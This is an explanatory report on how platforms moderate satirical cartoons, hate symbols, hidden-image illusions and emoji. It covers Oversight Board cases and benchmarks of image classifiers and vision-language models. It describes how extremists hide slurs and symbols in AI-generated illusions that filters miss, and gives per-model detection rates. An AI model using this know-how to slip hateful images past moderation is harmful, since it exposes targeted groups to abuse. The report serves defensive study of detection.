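| Colombian police cartoon | Removed | Dangerous organizations, then incitement | Hash match, after a reviewer's mistake | Restored |
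| "Two buttons" meme | Removed | Cruel and insensitive content, then hate speech | Human moderators | Restored |
| Women under the Taliban | Removed | Dangerous organizations | Not disclosed | Restored |
| Two college-protest cartoons | Removed | Dangerous organizations | Not disclosed | Both restored |
| Harris-Walz film poster | Removed | Bullying and harassment | A person, according to Meta | Restored |
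| "Media conspiracy" caricature | Left up | Hate speech | Not disclosed | Removed |
| Knin cartoon | Left up | Hate speech | About 40 reviewers, then software | Removed |

In all four cases where the source of the error is known, a person made the original mistake. Software then repeated it in two of them, the Colombian and Knin cases. These decisions are therefore weak evidence of how well image classifiers interpret satire, but better evidence that people also struggle to interpret it and that automation can spread a wrong human decision.

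The "two buttons" meme shows a sweating cartoon character choosing between two red buttons. In December 2020 a Facebook user in the United States replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag and labelled one button "The Armenian Genocide is a lie". The text on the other button was that the Armenians were terrorists who deserved what happened to them. The joke is that Turkey's government both denies the genocide and justifies it.

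Two moderators found that the meme broke the rules, but they chose different rules. Facebook told the user it had removed the meme as cruel and insensitive content. After an appeal, it decided that the real violation was hate speech but did not tell the user. The company argued that the sweating character could be condemning or embracing the two statements.

A majority of the Oversight Board disagreed, because people normally use this template to expose a contradiction. It also relied on the flag and on a "thinking face" emoji that the user had put before the picture. A minority thought the user might be endorsing the statements. The Board ordered Facebook to restore the meme.

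Meta removed the Taliban cartoon and the two campus cartoons under its policy on dangerous organizations, which restricts glorifying, supporting or representing groups on the company's list but allows people to report on, condemn or neutrally discuss them. Meta acknowledged in *Cartoons About College Protests* (2024) that it had removed both campus cartoons in error. It also reversed its decision on the Taliban cartoon after the Board raised the case.

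In August 2024 a Facebook user put the faces of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, the Democratic candidates in that year's US election, on the poster for the film *Dumb and Dumber*, in which the two figures pinch each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed the picture under a ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings". It told Reuters that the removal was a human error, according to The Star's *Facebook should keep up satirical Harris-Walz nipple-pinching post, oversight board says* (2024).

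Meta said it restored the picture because it doesn't count pinching through clothes as sexual activity, a reason unrelated to satire. In *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections*, the Oversight Board instead emphasized the satire, calling the picture a commonplace joke about prominent politicians. It worried that excessive enforcement could suppress criticism of candidates during an election.

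### How one mistake removed a Colombian cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitates the crest of the National Police but shows three officers with raised batons beating and kicking a person on the ground, beside a book and a pencil. It replaces the motto with "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick").

At some point a Meta reviewer wrongly entered the cartoon in a hash bank for criminal organizations. The Board's account does not explain how the cartoon got past the requirement that two reviewers agree. In January 2022, 16 months after the user posted the cartoon, the software matched it to the bank and Meta removed it. Some banks check only new uploads, but others also scan existing content. Before the removal, only three people had viewed the comment and nobody had reported it.

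The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason to incitement. Of 215 appeals against removals of the cartoon, 210 succeeded, so this user's was presumably one of the five that failed. None of the successful appeals led Meta to remove the image from the bank.

The number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but when the Oversight Board brought the case to the company a month later, nobody had reviewed and removed the entry. Meta then restored the comment, reversed all the remaining removals and cancelled the penalties users had received. The Board learned how many copies Meta had removed, but the company barred it from publishing the number.

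The software computes a hash from the picture alone, without using the caption, the conversation or the identity of the person posting, so a match cannot show that person's stance. Even a correct entry in a hash database can therefore cause wrong removals, for instance when a journalist or satirist posts an armed group's recruitment poster to condemn the group.

A bank can concentrate errors on a few images without increasing the average error rate. Suppose reviewers misjudge 1% of images, and 1,000 images each have 1,000 copies. If the reviewers judged every copy separately, they would make about 10,000 mistakes, spread over many images. If they judged each image once and a bank applied the verdict to every copy, they would misjudge about 10 images, which also makes about 10,000 mistakes. For a political cartoon, losing every copy is much worse than losing one in a hundred, because nobody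 can share it. Concentrated errors are easier to repair, though, since correcting about 10 entries fixes all of the mistakes.

Requiring two reviewers to agree would reduce a 1% error rate to 0.01% if their mistakes were independent. Mistakes about satire often won't be independent, because a cartoon that misleads one reviewer is likely to mislead another for the same reason.

In the Colombian case, the bank probably increased the number of errors. Reviewers misjudged the cartoon in 5 of 215 appeals, or about 2%. At that rate, people judging each copy separately would have removed about 23 of every 1,000 copies, while the bank was set to remove them all. Reviewers may be more careful with appeals than with first decisions, but they would have had to wrongly remove every copy to match the bank's error rate.

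Meta could also have found the mistake much earlier. If appeals against correctly banked images succeed 10% of the time, the chance that the first five independent appeals all succeed is 1 in 100,000. Five successful appeals in a row would have been reason enough to suspend the entry until someone checked it.

### What the Board asked for and what Meta changed

The Board recommended that Meta recheck banked images when many users appeal and many of those appeals succeed. It also asked Meta to set deadlines for removing wrong entries and to publish the rate at which harmless images enter the banks under each policy.

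Meta accepted the first two recommendations in part. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that suspends action on a group of matching images after a small number of successful appeals, so that people can review the images again. Meta expected more of the teams that run its banks to adopt this feature. Some established banks already identified images with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Staff can also move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which protects later copies from removal. Meta planned to keep separate time limits for separate banks rather than set one for all.

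Meta refused to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for a single part of its system would mislead people because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. This is a fair point about individual posts, but in the Colombian case, appeals corrected 210 removals without fixing the cause, and users who did not appeal got no remedy until the Board intervened. Meta could answer the objection by publishing both the share of banked images that proved harmless and the share of wrongful removals it later reversed.

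In its 2025 decision *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations*, the Oversight Board asked Meta to build a system that automatically flags when the company is removing large numbers of harmless posts, so the Board evidently considered the problem unsolved.

A circuit breaker also works only if users appeal, which they may not do over a comment that few people have seen. A more basic remedy would be to choose the bank's response according to how much stance matters. A bank can delete matching posts automatically or give guidance to reviewers. Automatic deletion makes sense for photographs of child sexual abuse, because no caption makes them acceptable. If the match is an armed group's logo or a cartoon about the police, it would be better to send the post to a reviewer who can see the caption.

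### Hateful cartoons that stayed up

Moderators can make the opposite error and miss an attack that a cartoon only implies because they are looking for an explicit one. The Oversight Board's 2022 decision *Knin cartoon* concerns an edited Pied Piper video that a Croatian page with over 50,000 followers posted in December 2021. The editor had renamed Hamelin as Knin, a Croatian city that ethnic Serbs held during the war of the 1990s. In the video, rats who want a "pure rat country" persecute the townspeople until a piper from the village of Čavoglave leads the rats into a tractor. The rats vanish, and everyone else lives happily ever after.

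Nobody in the video mentions Serbs, so a viewer has to know the history to understand the reference to them. In 1995 Croatian forces retook Knin in Operation Storm, and some Serbs fled on tractors. The singer of a well-known anti-Serb song comes from Čavoglave. A program that recognized only a Disney-style cartoon with rats and a tractor would have no basis for flagging the video.

Users reported the video 397 times, and human reviewers wrongly found no violation in about 40 separate decisions. All of the reviewers spoke Croatian, so a language barrier does not explain the mistake. Meta had told them to apply the letter of the policy and not to assess intent. They apparently took the ban on comparing people to animals to require an explicit comparison. Reviewers could have sent the video to a specialist team, which is allowed to consider intent, but none did.

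After reviewers had wrongly cleared the video a certain number of times, an automatic system closed further reports without review. This saves work when people repeatedly report a harmless post, but here it kept new reports from correcting the mistake. The video reached more than 380,000 views.

After the Board chose the case, Meta first removed the video for violating the "spirit" of the hate speech policy, then decided that it also violated the policy as written. The Board found that the video also violated the rule on incitement because it celebrates a violent expulsion. Meta had argued that expelling people without violence is not a violent threat, which is hard to accept given what happened in Knin. The Board told Meta to make clear that the hate speech policy covers implied references to a group if viewers would reasonably understand them, and Meta adopted this in part.

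The insult in the "media conspiracy" caricature was much easier to recognize. The Oversight Board's *Media conspiracy cartoon* describes a Jewish man with an exaggerated hooked nose and a Star of David marked "Jude", like the badges the Nazis forced Jews to wear. He holds a music box labelled "media", and a monkey labelled "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, sits on his shoulder. Meta's policy specifically banned both claims that Jews control the media and comparisons of Black people to apes.

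Meta left the picture up after a user reported it, and removed it only when the Board raised the case. A detector would have needed to connect the labels with the figures, because "media" and "BLM" are harmless words on their own.

A familiar cartoon character can also disguise a serious claim. According to the Oversight Board, Meta left up an Instagram meme from 2020 that used Squidward, from the children's series *SpongeBob SquarePants*, to spread false claims about the Holocaust.

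### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Recent cases include more AI-generated pictures. The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) covers three posts from the anti-immigrant riots of summer 2024. One contained an apparently AI-generated picture of four Muslim men, one waving a knife, chasing a crying toddler in a Union flag T-shirt, with the caption "wake up". The picture works like a political cartoon, in which the child stands for the country and the men stand for a whole religion.

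According to Guernsey Press' *Oversight Board to examine Facebook posts about summer riots* (2024), Meta's automated tools assessed three posts about the UK riots and left them up, and no person reviewed them. The Oversight Board overturned all three decisions. But in its *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2025), Meta said that one of the posts, a picture of men and a toddler, did not break its rules on incitement or hate speech. A better classifier that followed Meta's interpretation would also have left that post up.

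In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a digitally created picture of a Jewish man laughing with the devil. The caption claimed that Jews enable every evil force on the planet and blackmail politicians. Meta left the post up until the Board asked about it, and the Board published its decision in June 2026. The caption broke the rules on its own and the picture added little, so this was a simpler failure than the Knin video. In February 2026 the Board had also overturned two decisions to leave up racist monkey emoji, according to CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online.

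Moderators still remove criticism when they see only part of it. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* describes a case in which an Instagram user posted a political poem as a series of images. Moderators judged only one image, which contained slurs. Meta's *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* acknowledges that, in the full series, the author used the slurs to condemn how the government treats marginalized groups. The Board recommended letting moderators see every image in such a post before deciding. An automated system that scores each image separately would need the same change.

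### Why the cases do not give an error rate

These cases show how mistakes happen but not how often. The Oversight Board cannot hear every appeal and, according to its *New Cases Involve Posts Shared in Support of the UK Riots*, favours cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. Summary decisions are even less representative, because the Board issues them only when Meta has already admitted a mistake.

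The larger number of wrongful removals in the table also doesn't show that Meta removes satire more often than it overlooks hate. People whose cartoons are removed know about it and have a reason to appeal, while people who see a hateful cartoon may scroll past without reporting it.

The 98% success rate in the Colombian case is similarly limited because it describes one image that Meta had banked by mistake. To estimate the real rates, a researcher would need random samples of the cartoons Meta removes and those it leaves up, judged by people who know the local politics.

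Outsiders cannot draw those samples without Meta's help. The Oversight Board reports in *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* that it was still waiting for data on the accuracy of hate speech enforcement. Meta had launched a new measurement system and promised to share results as it matured. It had also declined to track how common attacks on particular groups are, citing limited resources.

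### Whether satire should be an exception

Facebook's hate speech policy had an exception for humour until the company dropped it after the 2020 civil rights audit. The company later told the Oversight Board that it could not define what is funny in a way that worked at scale. It kept a narrower exception for satire but did not publish it, and in 2021 it said in a statement about the "two buttons" case that it did not allow hate speech "even in the context of satire". Later that year the company agreed to publish the exception, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Will Clarify Its 'Satire Exception' for Moderating Content*.

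The main argument for an exception is that satirists often need to reproduce what they attack. Deleting the "two buttons" meme to protect Armenians would have silenced criticism made in their support. The Board's majority also rejected requiring users to declare their intent, because satire loses much of its effect when the author explains it.

However, Meta could have judged all the wrongly removed images in the table correctly without a satire exception. The Colombian cartoon and the Harris-Walz poster broke no rule, and the existing exception for condemnation covered the Taliban and campus cartoons. The majority also relied mainly on that exception for the "two buttons" meme, and mentioned satire only as another possible ground. These cases are stronger evidence that moderators misapply existing rules than that the rules need another exception.

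A satire exception matters more when the satirist invents the offensive words, because the exception for condemnation in Meta's hate speech policy covers "someone else's hate speech", which arguably does not include the speech of a made-up bigot. The Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) involved invented dialogue, a fictional thread on X in which Musk reacts to an offensive post. Meta removed the thread under its policy on dangerous organizations, then reversed the decision after the Board raised the case.

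The main objection to an exception for satire is that people can use it as an excuse. If the exception depends on what users say they meant, anyone who posts a racist cartoon can call it a joke. An exception based on form would cover the Knin video, which is an exaggerated and absurd parody about a political subject. The video also carried the name of a Croatian website that had already featured in a parliamentary debate about satire and free speech.

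Satire may cause harm even when its intentions are good. In the "two buttons" case, the minority thought the meme's statements could hurt the descendants of genocide survivors and increase the risk of discrimination. Some viewers will miss the irony, and others will enjoy the insult and ignore the criticism. The majority accepted that some people might misread the meme but saw no evidence that this would put Armenians at greater risk.

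A more workable exception would depend on the target, the person or group that looks bad once a viewer understands the joke. The target is a government in the "two buttons" meme and an armed group in the Taliban cartoon. In the Knin video it is an ethnic minority, so the exception would not apply however funny the video was. Even the dissenting minority in the "two buttons" case thought satire could be ambiguous as long as its target was clear. A moderator can judge the target from the picture and its context without knowing what the author intended.

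Applying any such exception takes time. The Board recommended giving moderators access to local experts and enough time to consult them. Since 2023, users have been able to add context to an appeal, for instance by explaining that a post is satire. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* reports more than 7.3 million appeals on Facebook and Instagram in the first 28 days of February 2024, or about 260,000 a day. Reviewing each appeal for one minute would take about 540 people working eight-hour days, and a ten-minute review would take about 5,400. A platform could use software to pick out appeals that mention satire or involve a cartoon, and reserve the longer review for those.

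People can disagree about the target of a post even after careful review. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, a decision from September 2026, concerns a realistic fake video in which a Scottish councillor welcomes refugees "even if they rape our women". The majority considered this hate speech because it accuses refugees as a group of a serious crime. A minority thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed views and deserved more protection as political speech.

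The video's realism weakens the case for protecting it. Viewers of a cartoon would know the quotation was invented, but many viewers of this video could believe the councillor had said it. The majority would have required a "High Risk" AI label if the video had not broken the hate speech rule. The label would identify the words as fake, but it would not remove the accusation against refugees.

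## Hate symbols, hidden images and emoji

A satirical cartoon gives moderators a scene to interpret, but a hate symbol may consist of only a few lines. This kind of abstraction, which removes visual detail until a few marks convey the meaning, causes different errors from artistic style. A detector that handles paintings well has a chance of recognizing a painted beating, because it still looks like a beating. A swastika doesn't look like anything it stands for, so people understand it only by learning a convention, and a detector won't learn that convention from more paintings.

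### How a drawing comes to stand for hatred

A drawing usually acquires a hateful meaning when a group repeatedly puts it next to slogans, uniforms or threats, until people recognize that meaning from the drawing alone. The drawing also keeps its earlier meanings. Hindus, Buddhists and Jains used the swastika as a sign of good fortune for thousands of years before the Nazi party adopted it in 1920, and they still do. Whether a swastika is a blessing or a threat can therefore depend on where it appears, such as the doorstep of a Hindu home or the wall of a synagogue.

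The American artist Matt Furie drew Pepe the Frog in 2005 as an easygoing comic character, and internet users turned him into a popular meme. Around 2016 white nationalists began posting him in Nazi uniform. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, then listed him as a hate symbol but noted that most uses were not hateful. In 2019 protesters in Hong Kong adopted him as a mascot for democracy.

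The "Happy Merchant" has far fewer innocent uses. It is a caricature of a grinning, hook-nosed Jewish man rubbing his hands. The drawing itself is insulting, like the "media conspiracy" caricature that Meta left up. People who are not antisemitic mostly reproduce it to report on it or condemn it.

Detectors vary greatly in how often they flag such drawings. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), led by the same researcher as *UnsafeBench*, tested six classifiers and nine vision-language models on 39 plain pictures of hate symbols, including the swastika, the Happy Merchant and the Confederate flag. GPT-4o flagged all of them, while Google's SafeSearch flagged 15%.

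GPT-4o's perfect score does not necessarily mean it can tell hateful uses of a symbol from harmless ones, because the test contained no temple swastikas or harmless Pepes. A program that flagged every swastika would have scored just as well. A filter that passes a bare symbol on a white background may require evidence of how the symbol is being used, or it may not recognize the symbol.

### Messages visible only from a distance

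Some AI-generated pictures look like an ordinary scene up close but show a word or symbol from a distance. In a well-known harmless example, the clothes of a crowd in a city street form the word "OBEY" when the viewer steps back or shrinks the picture.

Extremists have used the same effect. ADL's *Propaganda for Fun* documents an image of a winter cabin that contains a Totenkopf, a skull emblem popular with white supremacists, and another of a highway crowd that forms the Happy Merchant. In April 2024 a white supremacist group rented three billboards near Detroit, one of which showed Hitler's image in a mountain range. The company that sold the space apologized and said the messages had been "discreet enough to make it past the company's filters".

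To measure how often detectors miss such pictures, Qu and colleagues combined 62 hateful messages (23 slurs or slang terms and the 39 symbols) with 30 harmless scenes, which gave 1,860 pictures. Three annotators looked for the message in each picture and found it in 1,571, which became the test set. They saw it immediately in 1,031 of these, and in the other 540 only after the researchers had blurred or shrunk the picture.

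The table gives the percentage of pictures that each detector flagged. The vision-language models' figures are averages over three yes-or-no prompts, one of which told the model to look for an illusion.

| Detector | Slurs, shown openly | Symbols, shown openly | Slurs, hidden | Symbols, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Omni | 4.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Google's SafeSearch | 0.0 | 15.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
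| Microsoft's image moderation | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Microsoft's multimodal moderation | 21.7 | 43.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 65.2 | 23.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Q16 | 69.6 | 84.6 | 20.9 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4V | 82.6 | 53.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 87.0 | 89.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0 | 89.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1 | 59.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
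| LLaVA-Next | 8.7 | 43.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 73.9 | 82.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| CogVLM | 34.8 | 79.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| CogVLM-2 | 39.1 | 17.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Q16 did best, but even its scores of 20.9% and 24.5% may overstate what it recognized. The study reports these scores as accuracy, but every picture in its set is hateful, so they don't measure false alarms. Q16 raised many false alarms in *UnsafeBench*, where detectors generally scored poorly on hate, so it may have flagged some of the study's pictures because of the visible scene, such as a ruined building.

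A prompt that guided the models step by step to look for a large pattern raised LLaVA-Next to 10.2% on slurs and 9.0% on symbols, the best results for any of the nine models. The same prompt lowered GPT-4o to 0.4% on both.

The models failed because they could not make out the hidden symbols. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the failure, since GPT-4o had flagged every one of the symbols when they were shown openly. When Qu and colleagues hid single digits in 260 pictures and asked what the message was, the best model, Gemini 2, identified 9.5% of the digits.

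### Why the models see only the scene

Qu and colleagues trace the failure to the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers. They studied CLIP, which several of the tested detectors use for this step. CLIP produced similar numbers for pictures of the same scene whatever message they contained, and those numbers were closer to the ones for a description of the scene than to the ones for the message.

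They suggest three reasons: CLIP's training data, collected before 2021, contained few such pictures; the captions in that data usually describe the most obvious things in a picture; and CLIP processes a picture in one fixed way, whereas a person can squint or step back.

Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, add a more specific explanation. The hidden characters consist mainly of broad areas of light and dark, while the scene adds a lot of fine detail. Nearly all of CLIP's strongest attention fell on the characters in plain pictures of them, but only 59.6% did in the illusions. Filtering out fine detail raised this to 73.7%, and shrinking the picture as well raised it to 88.3%. This fits Gavrikov and colleagues' finding that current models rely less than people do on an object's coarse form when it conflicts with fine detail.

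Newer and larger models did no better. Tu and colleagues tested models on digits, letters and Chinese characters hidden in realistic scenes. GPT-5.2 read 3.3% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 3.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.2%, while ten people averaged 99.0%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, so these figures may not describe the best current ones.

*When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on words formed by the arrangement of people and things in a scene. No model read more than 2.1% of the words, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. The two versions have similar image-reading parts, so most of the larger one's extra parameters are in the part that handles language. GPT-4o read 90.6% of words that were plainly spelled out with objects such as seashells.

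People are less reliable when nobody has told them to look. Participants who knew about the hidden words found 95.75% of them. Others, who saw the posts without that hint, correctly judged whether they were harmful 71% of the time on phones and 64% on desktop computers. A message that viewers don't notice presumably does them little harm, but the people who post these pictures can supply the hint themselves, and a phone screen or a small preview makes the words easier to see.

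### Making the message visible to software

The obvious remedy is to blur the picture, as people do. When Qu and colleagues blurred each picture and then increased its contrast, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. Those figures again leave out false alarms. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) added harmless pictures with hidden digits and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful pictures caught and the share of harmless ones passed. Single filters of this kind scored at most about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

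Their own detector makes seven versions of each picture, including a blurred one and one reduced to outlines. It compares them with the same seven versions of every item in a library of known slurs, symbols and digits, and learns which versions to rely on for each picture. It caught 95.9% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the pictures with harmless digits, for a balanced accuracy of 93.2%.

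A platform can add a new symbol to the library without retraining the whole system, but the detector performed worse on families of symbols absent from its training data. The test also contained no ordinary photographs, which would make up almost everything a platform receives. Trees and clouds also form patterns by chance, and Cauberghs (2023), in *For the Lulz?*, asks how software can distinguish a deliberate message from a face that someone sees in the clouds.

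General models can also benefit from extra views of a picture. Tu and colleagues gave each model the original and three smoothed, shrunken copies. GPT-5.2's accuracy on realistic scenes rose to 50.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 56.6%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, accuracy across all the illusions rose from 13.0% to 84.0%. Its answers to ordinary questions about pictures changed little, and its time per picture rose from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds.

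Another approach is to train a small program to reconstruct the hidden pattern before a model reads it. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognized 6.3% of hidden outlines directly and 60.2% after reconstruction, which took about 7 milliseconds per picture. On pictures from one different generating setup, recognition after reconstruction was 4.8%, below the 22.6% that Tu and colleagues' method reached. Every picture in the main test contained a hidden pattern, so the test does not measure how often the program would find one that isn't there.

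Training the image-reading part also works. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,500 examples, and its accuracy on words formed by the scene rose from 0.5% to 89.3%. Showing three other models a few examples in the prompt had almost no effect. Detectors evidently can learn to recognize these patterns, but they need either training or changes to the images they are given.

### Monkey emoji aimed at Black people

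Software receives an emoji as a character code, so it identifies a monkey emoji correctly every time. Whether the emoji is harmful depends on what the writer means by it, which makes emoji more like slang than like drawings. Cohen Montemayor (2025), in *Policy Recommendations Regarding Meta Oversight Board Cases*, lists a juice box among the emoji that people use against Jews. It works because "juice" sounds like "Jews", which visual analysis would not reveal.

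The Oversight Board's decision *Emojis Targeting Black People* (February 10, 2026) concerns two posts from May 2025. A Facebook user in Brazil posted a film scene in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Added text named the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and referred to boys rising in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji. An Instagram user in Ireland replied to a video condemning racism, saying they looked forward to "some glorious fun" in the street with "all the [monkey emoji]".

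A total of 74 people reported the two posts, but both stayed up. Meta's classifier had flagged both as possible violations. It then rated the Brazilian post harmless, and took no action on the Irish comment because its confidence that the comment was in English was too low. The reports did not rank high enough for prompt human review. A routing fault sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese, and when users appealed, reviewers upheld both decisions. Meta removed the posts in July 2025, after the Board had chosen the cases.

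Some of these were accidents, but Meta's settings also favoured leaving such posts up. The company told the Board that its classifiers prioritize explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals. Since January 2025 it has generally removed hateful conduct only after a report from users or partner organizations. It has also added language models that recheck posts, mainly those already flagged for removal. This can prevent the removal of a harmless post but doesn't catch hateful posts that the first classifier let through.

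The reason for the caution is that people use the monkey emoji in different ways. The Board looked at the 150 most popular public posts with the emoji on Facebook and Instagram over a year, and most were animal videos, memes or pranks. In discussions of Black people, some users meant the emoji as an insult, some used it to describe racism they had experienced, and some who appeared to be Black used it about themselves. The insulting use was common in posts about football. The decision also cites a 2020 study that found more than 3,000 abusive tweets to footballers in England. Of these, 56% were racist, and nearly 500 of the racist tweets (29%) used emoji.

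The Board asked Meta to audit the data that trains its hate classifiers and to keep adding examples of emoji use in all languages, including new hateful uses. It also asked for better coordination against hate campaigns that don't name their targets, and for active monitoring of emoji before, during and after major sporting events such as the 2026 World Cup.

In *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), updated in April 2026, Meta says it is implementing the Board's first and third requests in full and already does what the second asks. Its answer on training data falls short of the status Meta gives it. The Board wanted detailed results from a first audit, but Meta replied that its data already covers emoji across languages and generally changes daily, and that it would consider how to share "relevant insights" confidentially. It promised a later report on the World Cup. Meta also expects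 more advanced AI to get better at following changing code words and emoji meanings. For now, that AI works alongside the classifiers and human reviewers.

### Hatred in a pleasing style

A picture can also combine abstraction and style. Several field reports argue that an attractive style helps hatred spread. Cauberghs, writing for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), found AI-generated pictures on the forum 4chan that showed Mickey Mouse as a concentration camp guard and SpongeBob flying a plane into the World Trade Center. He argues that humour makes hate more accessible, especially to young people. ADL stresses that people can also make AI images quickly, in large numbers and without artistic skill.

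The largest collection comes from India. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* analyses 1,326 images and videos that 297 accounts posted on X, Facebook and Instagram between May 2023 and May 2025. Some show Muslims as snakes in skullcaps. That insult depends on a symbol, so it would work in any style. Others imitate the soft, hand-drawn look of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Scroll.in reports that these included depictions of the demolition of the Babri Masjid, a mosque that a Hindu nationalist crowd tore down in 1992.

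According to the Center, the style made violent content seem palatable, even funny, and broadened its reach among younger audiences. The effect on tone is plausible, and posts did surge in March 2025, when Ghibli imitations were widely popular. The evidence for a wider reach among younger people is thin, because the headline figures include no comparison between stylized and realistic pictures and no breakdown of the audience by age. The theme with the most engagement was the sexualization of Muslim women. The researchers also chose accounts with large followings and a record of hateful posts, so their collection cannot be used to estimate how common such pictures are.

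Only one of the 187 posts reported to the platforms had been removed when the Center published its findings. That suggests substantial underblocking, although the Center selected posts using a United Nations definition of hate speech, which may be broader than the platforms' rules.

A gentle style is not by itself evidence of hatred. GNET also describes Ghibli-style pictures of mourning widows in tributes after an attack, and objects that they beautified violence and added to polarization. But a picture of a grieving widow is not hateful toward anyone, and a filter that treated the style as a warning sign would remove expressions of sympathy.

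### Symbol lists and judgments of context

A platform can remove every match to a list of banned symbols, or it can judge each use in context. If the software recognizes a listed symbol perfectly, the list's precision for that symbol is the share of its uses that break the rule. A list therefore works well for an emblem that almost nobody uses innocently, but very badly for an emoji with many innocent uses.

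As an example with invented figures, suppose 100,000 posts contain a monkey emoji and 2% of them are racist, while 1,000 posts contain a neo-Nazi emblem and 90% of them glorify Nazism. Suppose also that a system that judges context catches 70% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 3% of the others.

| | Harmful posts removed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey emoji, by list | 2,000 of 2,000 | 98,000 of 98,000 |
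| Monkey emoji, by context | 1,400 of 2,000 | 2,940 of 98,000 |
| Nazi emblem, by list | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 |
| Nazi emblem, by context | 630 of 900 | 3 of 100 |

Judging context is clearly better for the emoji, but it still removes two harmless posts for each racist one, so a person should check posts before removing them. The choice is harder for the emblem, because judging context avoids removing 97 harmless posts, perhaps from museums and journalists, but leaves up 270 that praise Nazism.

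Lists also miss new codes, because they contain only what somebody has already noticed. People who use code words can switch to new ones faster than a company updates its list. Reviewers or models could catch a new code from its context, but this requires knowledge of the language, the sport and the local insults.

Meta already combined the two methods in the emoji cases. Its internal guidance listed the monkey emoji as a possible insult and required reviewers to consider the whole post, but they still got both posts wrong. A list would have been more useful earlier, for deciding which posts reviewers saw first. A monkey emoji in a post about Black footballers, with a dozen reports against it, is a strong reason for someone who reads Portuguese to review the post quickly, though a poor reason to remove it automatically.

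Hiding a hate symbol inside another picture is itself evidence of intent, since a Hindu family, for example, has no reason to conceal a swastika in a picture of a winter cabin. Once software has found a listed hate symbol hidden in a picture, the main innocent explanations are that the pattern arose by chance or that someone is exposing the trick, and a reviewer can usually recognize both. Waiting for user reports works badly for these pictures because the people most likely to notice the symbol are often those who enjoy it.

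## Disagreement between annotators and between cultures

An image detector's error rate measures how often its answers differ from labels, which are people's decisions about which images break a rule. The rate can therefore change when different people do the labelling, even if the software stays the same.

To label images, researchers usually write a definition of the harm and have annotators judge each image independently. The researchers then combine the answers into one label, most often by majority vote. The annotators may be the researchers themselves, trained staff of a labelling company or members of the public recruited through a website such as Prolific.

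In *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024), people in five countries judged the same 300 memes. By majority vote, the American annotators labelled 51% of the memes hateful and the Indian annotators 60%, and the two groups agreed on 67%. These figures imply that about 21% of the memes were hateful only by the Indian labels and about 12% only by the American ones. A detector that reproduced the American labels perfectly would therefore miss 35% of the memes that are hateful by the Indian labels and flag 30% of those that are not.

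### Measuring agreement with kappa

The share of images on which annotators agree can be misleading, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Suppose two annotators, A and B, each judge 100 images.

| | B answers "unsafe" | B answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| A answers "unsafe" | 20 | 10 |
| A answers "safe" | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 images. Each of them answered "unsafe" 30% of the time, so if they had chosen images at random they would have agreed on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

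kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. If two annotators each flag five of 100 images as unsafe, and only one image is flagged by both, they agree on 92 images. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. This matters for moderation because most harms are rare.

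Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger groups of annotators. The measures differ in detail, so scores from different studies are only roughly comparable. None of them shows whether the labels are right, because annotators who share a prejudice or a misunderstanding can agree perfectly.

### Four sources of disagreement

Some annotators click too fast, get tired or misread the question. Researchers can catch much of this carelessness with test questions. Bui and colleagues put four test questions into each batch of memes and kept an annotator's answers only if the annotator passed the explicit one and at least two of the other three.

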